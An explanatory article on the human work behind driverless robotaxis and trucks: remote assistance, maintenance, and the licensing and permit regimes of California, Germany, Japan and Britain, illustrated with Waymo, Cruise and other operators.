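# Human supervision of self-driving vehicles in service: licensing, remote help, maintenance and inspection

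## What human work remains once a vehicle drives itself?

A driverless vehicle carries passengers or goods on public roads with nobody on board who is ready to take over the driving. Most of those in service are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app, and a smaller number are trucks. The automated driving system, which consists of hardware and software, steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. People still do much of the other work, including licensing the vehicle, advising it remotely when it cannot resolve a situation, fetching it when it stops, and maintaining and inspecting it. Most of these people work for the operator, the company that runs the vehicles, which may not be the company that developed the driving system.

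A human taxi driver does a lot besides driving. The driver holds a licence and pays the fine when the car runs a red light. The driver also feels a tyre going soft, wipes a dirty headlamp, and finds another route when a street party shuts the road. If the car breaks down, the driver gets it to the kerb, and if a police officer walks up, the driver winds down the window and talks to the officer.

Leah Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston, three researchers at George Washington University, used occupational data, interviews, archives and direct observation to trace where tasks go when a taxi service automates. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that they found some tasks are split among several roles, others merge into one new or larger job, and some jobs exist only because the automation needs support.

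Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that dominates the American market, is the best-documented case. Its remote agents advise the vehicles, while a separate US-based team deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that trained drivers can also operate the cars in person when necessary. Responsibility for traffic offences would move to the manufacturer under California DMV's *Express Terms*, the proposed text of revised rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law would issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The rules count the developer of the driving system as a manufacturer.

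| What a human taxi driver does | Who does it for a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| Steers, brakes, watches the road, signals | The automated driving system |
| Holds a driving licence | The company, through a permit for its vehicles |
| Notices worn tyres and dirty lights | Mechanics and cleaners at a depot |
| Judges odd situations | The automated driving system first, then a remote agent if the system requests help |
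| Moves a broken-down car | A field crew, who drive it away by hand or have it towed |
| Speaks to police and firefighters | A remote team with special training, sometimes joined by field staff |
| Answers for traffic violations | The manufacturer, in California |
| Helps passengers, finds lost property | Customer support staff, with cleaners at the depot |

The division is less clean on the street. An officer who wants to keep cars out of a burning block can wave a human driver away. For driverless cars the California text adds another channel, an "emergency geofencing message": officials send the company a location, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. But an officer standing at a junction still has only hands and a whistle, and there the automated driving system has to read the gesture itself. It does not always manage. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its vehicles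 because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported. (A recall is a formal safety correction that a company notifies to the regulator.)

In an earlier study, published in 2024, Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston modelled the replacement of traditional taxi services by robotaxis. They estimated that frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, so roughly a quarter to two-fifths would remain in some form, with somewhat better pay. They used company and regulatory documents, observation of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts, but the result is a scenario that depends, as Salvador points out, on assumptions about how many vehicles each worker can support.

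### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, which California's rules incorporate. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, with the human supervising throughout at both levels. Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 features, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

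At Level 3 the system drives by itself in limited conditions, and the human may look away but has to take the wheel on request. Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to offer such a system, in 2021. It could take over on some German and American motorways in heavy traffic and good weather, at speeds up to 95 km/h, and it gave the driver ten seconds' warning to take the wheel back. Mercedes dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026, and BMW reportedly plans to drop its own. A Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a human could, but the IEA does not expect one soon.

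Robotaxis and driverless trucks are Level 4 vehicles. Within set limits, a Level 4 system does all the driving. If a sensor fails or thick fog sets in, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help from anyone inside. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat provides that backup, so the seat cannot be empty. The level describes what the developer designed the system to do and does not guarantee how well the system does it. An employee in the front seat does not lower the level, and under the California text, a person who sits in the car to monitor it does not change how the state classifies the vehicle.

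The levels rest on a definition of the *driving task* (the "dynamic driving task" in the standards), which is the real-time work of handling a vehicle in traffic. The California DMV lists steering, acceleration and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. It leaves out "strategic" functions, which are deciding when to travel, where to go and which waypoints to pass through, and it does not list vehicle checks such as inspecting the tyres.

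The *operating domain* ("operational design domain") is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system, including geography, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A domain can vary within one company and shrink suddenly. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November 2026, the California DMV restricted the company's freeway driving in the state after cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its other markets, a step that *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes as voluntary. The cars kept working on surface streets, but their permitted domain no longer included freeways.

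A *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when its trip cannot or should not continue. The California definition does not require the vehicle to be out of anyone's way. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may have worked as designed and still block a bus or an ambulance. If the car cannot continue from there and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, the stop is an *immobilisation*.

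### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

People in control rooms do different jobs, though news reports often describe them as if they all did the same one. Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street that a water company has just closed, where a van is parked across both lanes but there are no cones or signs yet.

In *remote monitoring*, a person in a control room watches the car's camera feed or a status display and sees that the car has stopped. That person may alert a colleague but sends nothing to the car.

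In Waymo's version of *remote assistance*, the automated driving system sends a request to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and might reply that the street is closed and the car should turn round and take the next one. The system still makes the turn and monitors for cyclists, and it can reject the advice. California's definition lets a remote assistant give a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, and prompt it to reach a minimal risk condition, but not drive it.

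In *remote driving*, a person who is not in the driver's seat steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, for example to back it out of a street.

Waymo classes its agents' work as assistance rather than driving. It rejects a common comparison with airline dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, whereas its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. All of its agents must still hold driving licences. The distinction between assistance and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Los Angeles Times reported that an agent can sometimes map a route for a car around an obstacle. Choosing waypoints is a strategic function and so falls outside the driving task, but mapping a route three car lengths long around a van is fairly close to steering.

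In the road-closure example, the car might also fail to register that the road is closed. Waymo's documents for the November recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury, Rivers reported. In an earlier recall, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that its cars might enter construction zones at speed. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or because it did not recognise the construction zone. Assistance of this kind can only help with problems that the vehicle detects, because the system sends a request only when it recognises something unusual.

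### How many vehicles are in service

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, by the IEA's count. Waymo led in the United States, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai led in China. Dubai and Abu Dhabi also had commercial services. Europe was further behind. A 2026 report from Paris in Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, said companies were launching trials in several European capitals, but none was yet scheduled in France.

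The total is certainly higher by now, because Waymo alone has added about 1,500 vehicles since February. It had around 700 in January 2025 and 3,000 in February 2026. The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 in June, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). The November recalls cover 4,488, which appears to be the entire fleet. These counts are of vehicles fitted with the system, some of which will be in a depot on any given day.

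Reports differ on whether Waymo operates in 13 areas or 15 cities, with 15 more cities listed as "up next", according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The vehicles are spread unevenly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio. Even a city with a few dozen cars needs somebody to clean them and somebody to go out when one stops.

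Weekly trip numbers are less certain. Waymo reported more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. On 17 November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million trips each week". FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates between 550,000 and 700,000, because driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million miles a week. However, that mileage includes empty running and testing. State data are more reliable for California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates that this is about 357,000 a week, which would be at least half of Waymo's trips.

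Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they now drive in the state, so nobody is on board to report a strange noise or a door that has not shut.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 to the same reporting. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in late November, so the interim goal looks well out of reach. Other companies are growing as well. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

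Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage than driverless taxis. The first began commercial operation on American public roads in 2025, and the IEA expects trips between freight hubs to be the first significant use, because motorway routes are predictable. People will still have to load and unload the freight, a job that taxis don't create because passengers get in and out by themselves.

### Company fleets and private cars

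All these arrangements depend on a company operating the vehicle. A robotaxi operator can staff a control room through the night and bring its cars back to a depot where people inspect and clean them. It also knows which vehicles it has and what they can do. Waymo used its own records of each vehicle's software and driverless capabilities to decide which ones the construction-zone recall should cover. It told NHTSA it could do this because it owned every vehicle that might be affected.

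A household has no overnight staff to look after its car. This hardly matters with a Level 2 or Level 3 car, because a licensed driver is still in the seat and can deal with a flat tyre or a police officer much as before. But the owner of a private Level 4 car might be asleep in the back, or at home while the car collects a child from school, and might not know that a camera had slipped out of line. Somebody would have to sell the household the missing services. The California DMV has allowed for something like this by defining an "automated driving system service" that a manufacturer provides to an "end user", meaning a registered owner or lessee who did not make the vehicle.

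The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi ride, but a robotaxi operator has to pay for sensors, computers, extra maintenance and a control centre instead. The IEA estimates that Waymo has cut the cost of a vehicle from more than $100,000 to about $70,000. Even so, robotaxi rides in the United States and China still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing. Operators try to recover their costs by keeping each car busy. A family car is parked for most of the day, so its share of a control centre's cost would be spread over very few trips.

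## Who holds the licence when nobody is driving?

An ordinary driving licence names one person. The state tests that person once, often in one car, and the licence then covers almost any ordinary car on any public road. If the holder drives badly enough, the state withdraws the licence, which takes only that driver off the road.

A driverless taxi has no human driver to test, and the same software drives every car in the fleet. Instead of licensing a driver, governments approve the type of vehicle and authorise the company that develops or runs it. Some countries also require a named person to supervise remotely.

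### Approving the vehicle

In Europe a manufacturer cannot sell a new car model until a public authority has approved it, under a system called *type approval*. A testing body checks sample vehicles and design documents against the regulations. The authority then issues a certificate for the whole type, and other EU countries accept it.

The United States relies on *self-certification*. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no official has to approve it before it goes on sale. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order a recall. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well an automated driving system drives. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. The law firm Covington notes in its guide to California's new rules that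 the agency neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions.

A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal permission to drive itself. A vehicle built without them usually needs a federal exemption, because several of the standards assume a human at the controls. Zoox received one in July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles a year, the most that federal law allows under one exemption. The exemption waives particular equipment rules and does not certify how well the vehicle drives. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require developers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to operate.

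The EU has type approval for the driving system as well as the car. Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in 2022 and amended in March 2026, sets out what a fully automated vehicle must be able to do and how a testing body should check that it can. The approval covers only the vehicle, and national traffic law still determines whether it may operate without a driver, on which roads and under whose supervision.

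The United Nations is also working on a common standard. Its vehicle forum, WP.29, writes rules that Europe, Japan and many other countries apply. One of the forum's working parties finished a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect only after a notice period of at least six months, so this one would not take effect before the turn of the year even if the forum approved it in June. The United States is outside the treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and American companies would still certify their own vehicles.

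### California's permits, step by step

The federal government does not check driving ability, so American states have had to decide how much to require. California, which requires a great deal, approved new rules on 28 April 2026 to replace its 2018 rules. The text is now final, including the parts on traffic violations and emergency geofencing.

Under the California DMV's testing rules, a company begins with a *drivered testing permit*. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it must give the department the identification number, licence plate and software version of every test car. A fee of $3,600 covers up to ten vehicles and twenty test drivers. Each test driver also needs a personal permit, with a paper copy in the car. To qualify, a driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and have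 had no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years. The company may not charge for rides.

It must also submit a safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The safety case must cover what happens when a component fails and when every component works but the system misjudges the scene, as well as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Covington reports that commenters objected to the breadth of this requirement, which goes beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case, and that the DMV rejected the objection.

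The company can apply for a *driverless testing permit* after 50,000 miles of automated driving with a test driver on public roads in the intended operating domain. It must also keep the drivered permit valid, tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use and at what hours, and publish a plan that shows police and firefighters how to approach, disable and move an empty car.

A company can apply for a *deployment permit* after its vehicles have driven another 50,000 miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat. The permit covers commercial service and selling or leasing the vehicles to the public. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department must be satisfied that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable", as Covington points out, so the department has a lot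 of discretion.

A developer of trucks or other vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which the old rules excluded from the programme, must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Up to 400,000 of those may be driven in other states, so the developer needs a million miles in total, at least 200,000 of them in California. Its trucks must then keep to specified routes. They may use streets with a limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase.

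The mileage thresholds are low compared with what a large fleet drives. Waymo's cars cover about 6 million miles a week, so together they drive 50,000 miles in less than an hour and a half. A newcomer with ten cars would have to drive each one 5,000 miles. A 50,000-mile test is long enough to expose a fault that turns up every few hundred miles, but it can show almost nothing about deaths, since there is roughly one for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on its judgement of the safety case.

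Most companies have not got past the first stage. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing in June, counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six companies had received permits to test without a driver, and three had received permits to deploy driverless vehicles. One of those three, Cruise, had lost its permit. The paper is inconsistent about how many were still active.

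A robotaxi company also needs permission from a different agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, before it can charge passengers. The April rules do not change the commission's requirements. The two agencies have not always agreed. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours of the day, and within days the DMV was trying to get the company to run fewer cars.

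Each car still needs ordinary registration too. The registration card and the ownership certificate must both identify it as autonomous.

### How long a permit lasts, and what needs a new one

Testing permits run for two years, and the company must apply to renew them at least 60 days before they expire. A deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

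The company needs the regulator's approval to add a new area, type of road or vehicle model, to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, or to change the days or hours of operation. It also needs approval to change the automation level or to lift a restriction it declared earlier, such as one on driving in fog. As the rule stands, every such application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. Covington warns companies to allow time for the regulator's review when they plan even operational changes.

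New software is not on the list of changes that require an amended permit. A company can release an update that changes how its cars behave at every junction in San Francisco without applying for one, as long as the area, roads, speeds, hours and so on stay the same. This is a considerable gap, since the software does the driving. A practical reason for it is that waiting for approval would also delay urgent repairs. The rules oblige companies to offer updates at least once a year, or sooner where safety requires.

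Anyone who buys a Level 4 car in California will depend on a permit that belongs to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must explain this to the buyer. If the DMV suspends the permit, the company must stop deploying the affected vehicles with the automated feature switched on and notify their owners. A household could therefore lose the use of its driving system because the same system did something dangerous in another city.

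### A traffic ticket for a company

Before this summer, a Californian police officer who saw an empty car run a red light had nobody to cite. The notice of noncompliance has been available since 1 July 2026. (The Assembly paper gives the starting date as 1 January, but the rule and the department's memo to the industry, California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), both give 1 July.)

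At a traffic stop, the officer can tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming. The officer then puts the notice with the car's registration and insurance documents, or hands it to an employee at the scene. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged.

The manufacturer has 72 hours from receipt to pass the notice on to the DMV. An officer who thinks the car's driving put people in danger can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV can ask for video and sensor data, including the system's braking and steering commands. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses the deadline.

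A weakness of this procedure is that, after a traffic stop, the DMV may hear of a violation only from the company that committed it. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send one copy to the DMV and another to the manufacturer, but the rule imposes no such duty after a stop. The Assembly paper raises the same worry and adds that officers have no clear way to check that a notice arrived.

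A notice carries no fixed penalty, either. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and collects points, and loses the licence after enough points. For a company, according to a statement quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the DMV will investigate and decide what correction to require, if any. It may act against the permit if the company cannot fix the problem. The department does not appear to have published a count of the notices issued since July, so it is hard to tell whether officers use them much or whether they have led to any action.

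Parking tickets, by contrast, do carry fines. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to city data reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 come to nearly $1 million, or under $120 a ticket. The fleet grew a lot over this period, so the rise does not show that the cars park worse than before, but it does suggest that the company can tolerate fines of this size. A threat to its permit would be harder to tolerate, provided that the regulator is willing to carry it out.

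### Cruise and the case for smaller penalties

Under the 2018 rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and by June 2026 it had acted against only two companies, by the Assembly paper's count. The first was Pony.ai, after one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The driving system had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds earlier, because a diagnostic check could register a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The recall that followed covered three vehicles. The company corrected the code straight away, but it did not get its permit back until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver on board.

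The other company was Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. In August 2023, days after the utilities commission had approved its expansion, Cruise cars got in the way of emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut down the whole service and had no power to order a lesser restriction, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

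On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, threw them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Later that month the DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits. (The order was a suspension, although the Assembly paper also describes it as a revocation.) The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by showing officials the video but pausing it before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors later stopped paying for the service.

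The April 2026 rules give the DMV the powers it lacked that August. It can now order a company to reduce its fleet, avoid certain areas or types of road, stop driving in certain weather, shorten its hours, or have an employee ride in the car. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the order takes effect at once. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing it has dealt with the problem.

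Limits of this kind would have worked well for the street blockages of August 2023 but would have been much less useful in October. A regulator has to trust a company's data to lift or adjust a restriction sensibly, and by then the DMV had reason to doubt what Cruise was showing it. The new rules therefore still allow immediate suspension when a company misrepresents safety information.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations, a prominent example of the new approach. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot continue driverless freeway runs as tests. The DMV found that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California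 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Besides the construction-zone incidents, a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. The restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV could probably have suspended Waymo's entire fleet immediately. An open federal recall of the driving system is grounds for doing so for the vehicles it covers, and Waymo's November recalls appear to cover all of them. Under the old rules, the department would have had to choose between suspending the vehicles and negotiating. This time it barred Waymo from the roads where the trouble had occurred and let the city service continue.

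A company that objects to an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a DMV official the director appoints, hears the case, so the first appeal goes to the agency that made the order. For an ordinary suspension, the DMV must give 30 days' notice, and the company can have its hearing before the suspension begins. These powers apply only in California.

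### Germany and Japan require a supervisor

German law gives a specific person a role when a vehicle has no driver. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and issued an ordinance with the details in 2022. A vehicle needs three approvals before its first trip. First, the manufacturer applies for an operating permit for the vehicle, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants. The authority responsible under state law then approves the operating area, after checking that the vehicle can handle the roads there. Finally, the registration office can register the vehicle.

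The vehicle's keeper, in practice the operator, must also provide *technical supervision*. The statute defines the technical supervisor as a natural person, so a company or software cannot fill the post. This person must be able to switch the vehicle off while it is operating and to approve manoeuvres it proposes, but nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously.

An automated driving system may not break a traffic rule on its own. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid white line, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition and proposes a way round. The supervisor assesses the situation and approves or refuses the manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves, the car drives itself across the line. The arrangement resembles Waymo's remote assistance, except that German law makes it compulsory and assigns the decision to a person who can be identified afterwards. The supervisor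 must also contact the passengers and arrange for the vehicle's safety when it stops and cannot continue.

The ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical education, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in a field like automotive or electrical engineering, as well as a driving licence for the class of vehicle and training from the manufacturer. California requires personal permits for remote drivers, but its remote assistants need only an ordinary driving licence and the company's own training and certification. An engineering diploma may not help anyone judge whether a car can safely pass a van, though it would be more useful for interpreting a fault message. Requiring a technical education makes supervisors harder to recruit, so an operator that wants a large fleet needs each of them to be able to look after many vehicles.

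Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, under an amended Road Traffic Act. The operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, with a plan of the route, times and staff. The commission consults the local mayor before deciding. The vehicle needs separate approval from the transport ministry. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or monitor it remotely, and must be able to send somebody to the scene of an accident.

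The first permit under this law went to a small service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, in May 2023. Its carts follow a fixed path at little more than walking pace. That October one of them touched an unattended bicycle, and the operator halted the service for several months while it found and fixed the cause. A permit this narrow makes clear what has been approved, but an operator that wants to serve a whole region has to repeat the process many times.

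### Britain separates the developer from the operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes two kinds of company responsible for self-driving vehicles in Britain. The first, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is typically the manufacturer or the software developer, and is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act sets the level of safety by reference to careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

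Some authorised vehicles will have a *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who may have to take over. This person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is engaged, but remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The Act requires a *licensed operator* for journeys without a user-in-charge. The operator oversees the trip and deals with breakdowns and stranded vehicles. One company may be both developer and operator, or a developer may supply driving systems to several operators.

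The split makes sense when different companies control different things. The regulator can hold the developer responsible if a car misjudges a cyclist, and the operator responsible if the car then blocks a bus lane for two hours because nobody came to fetch it. Responsibility is harder to assign when both companies contribute to a failure. A car might stop because its software misread a barrier and stay there because the control room was short of staff, and each company would have a reason to blame the other.

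The regulator will be able to fine companies, order them to fix problems, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation or a licence. Both kinds of company must also name a person responsible for the safety information they provide. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime, and the named person can be prosecuted along with the company. If such a law had applied to Cruise, a particular executive might have faced questions about the paused video.

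Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. Until then, a permit scheme, which ministers brought forward to spring 2026, allows small pilot services that resemble taxis and buses.

| Place | What the company needs | Which individual the law singles out |
|---|---|---|
| California | Testing and deployment permits, plus a utilities commission permit for paid robotaxi rides | Test drivers and remote drivers, who have personal permits |
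| Germany | An operating permit for the vehicle and an approved operating area | The technical supervisor |
| Japan | Permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, and ministry approval of the vehicle | The supervisor of the service |
| Britain, from 2027 | Authorisation for the developer, a licence for the operator | The person nominated to answer for safety information |

### Licensing companies or licensing people

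The case for licensing the company starts with the fact that its vehicles can all make the same mistake. When Waymo's software misread a construction zone, every car running that software was liable to do the same, whereas a human driver's error is that driver's alone. Better-qualified remote agents or mechanics could not have prevented it. The company chose the software and can change it, and it has the records and the money to pay for damage.

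Licensing individuals for the system's driving would be unfair as well as ineffective. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez had not been watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her job was to watch the road, so some personal responsibility was reasonable. A German technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre from a control room has less information to judge by. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

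Company licensing also has drawbacks. The regulator relies on the company for much of its information, as it did with the Cruise video and still does with a notice left in a car's document holder. The regulator will also hesitate to use its most severe penalty, suspension. Suspending one taxi driver inconveniences hardly anybody, but suspending Waymo in California would end more than a million and a half rides a month, and more people will object as the fleet grows. The graded restrictions solve part of this problem because an official can bar a company's cars from freeways for a few weeks instead of suspending the whole service.

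Individual licences still seem worth having where one person's skill or honesty changes the outcome. A remote driver who steers a car out of a junction is driving, and California is right to ask for that person's driving record. The British nominated individual fills a different need, because a company cannot go to prison for hiding evidence and its shareholders pay the fine. The case for a technical supervisor is less clear, and depends on whether the supervisor has time to look, enough information to judge and real power to refuse. Without those, the post mainly identifies someone to name after an accident.

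## What does a remote agent do when a vehicle asks for help?

A remote agent usually has a few seconds to look at a scene and answer. Companies had published fairly little about this work until February 2026, when Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to each of seven developers. He asked what agents can make a vehicle do, how often they step in, where they work and how the companies make sure agents are sober (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

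All seven companies had replied by the end of March. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*. The other replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The replies are self-reported, and most companies withheld figures they regard as trade secrets.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo described the process most fully in its letter. In the earlier example, a water company's van has blocked a street. The automated driving system detects the van but cannot determine whether it is about to move or will stay all afternoon, so it sends a request. Waymo's system also sends requests when it could confidently carry on but might benefit from more context.

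Software then matches the request with an agent. Waymo's agents wait in a common pool. Each agent is certified for certain kinds of request, receives only those kinds, and can open only the tools for them.

While the agent looks, the system keeps driving, or keeps the car waiting if there is nowhere to go. Motional's cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly at this point. If the van pulls away in the meantime, the car can continue without an answer. Waymo's system resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies.

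If the van stays put, the agent has to judge the scene from the vehicle's sensors. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the sensors pick up, and can see the system's planned next move. The agent might suggest a path around the van. Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average.

The system then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, because a cyclist may have come up beside the van since the agent looked. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car did not follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the agent suggested merging again, and the car merged. May Mobility's system can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo tests every software release to check that its system still refuses unsafe paths.

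After that the agent goes back to the pool, and the company keeps a log of the exchange. Motional also uses its agents' answers as training data, so that its cars will need less help.

The check on the agent's answer is weak when the system asks for help because it cannot interpret what its sensors detect. Sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but if the system needs to know whether a road is closed, it has little evidence to contradict a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that followed the letters, describes a Waymo car in Austin that relied on an agent's incorrect information and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

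Sometimes a vehicle gets no answer because the connection drops or no agent is free. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office takes these arrangements as evidence that the vehicles depend on their agents. The vehicles do depend on agents to finish the trip, but the companies maintain that a vehicle can avoid a crash without any help.

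### What the requests are about

The simplest requests from Waymo's cars don't involve driving, and can include checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the last passenger left a mess. Agents also confirm collisions. An alert should reach them within about a tenth of a second, but a car that detects a collision pulls over whether or not anyone confirms it. More complex tasks include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate Event Response Team, made up of the company's most senior agents, handles crashes and emergencies.

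At May Mobility, which works with transit authorities, the vehicle often makes the first proposal. This may be a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and an agent approves it or suggests something else. Motional works similarly. If one of its cars is held up in a crowded pick-up area and would otherwise wait for the traffic to clear, an agent can suggest two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane. This is close to what a German technical supervisor does when a car needs to cross a solid line.

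Tesla's agents also answer calls from passengers. The agents can lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, change its destination, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Both figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether agents now step in less often overall. The shift suggests that agents' training has to keep changing, because experience with earlier problems may not help much with new ones.

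### Moving a vehicle from a distance

Five of the seven companies rule out direct control. Aurora presents this partly as a security measure, because its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration commands, even from an intruder.

Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The California DMV text defines a remote driver as somebody who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time. Choosing when a stopped car moves and at what steering angle looks very much like part of that task.

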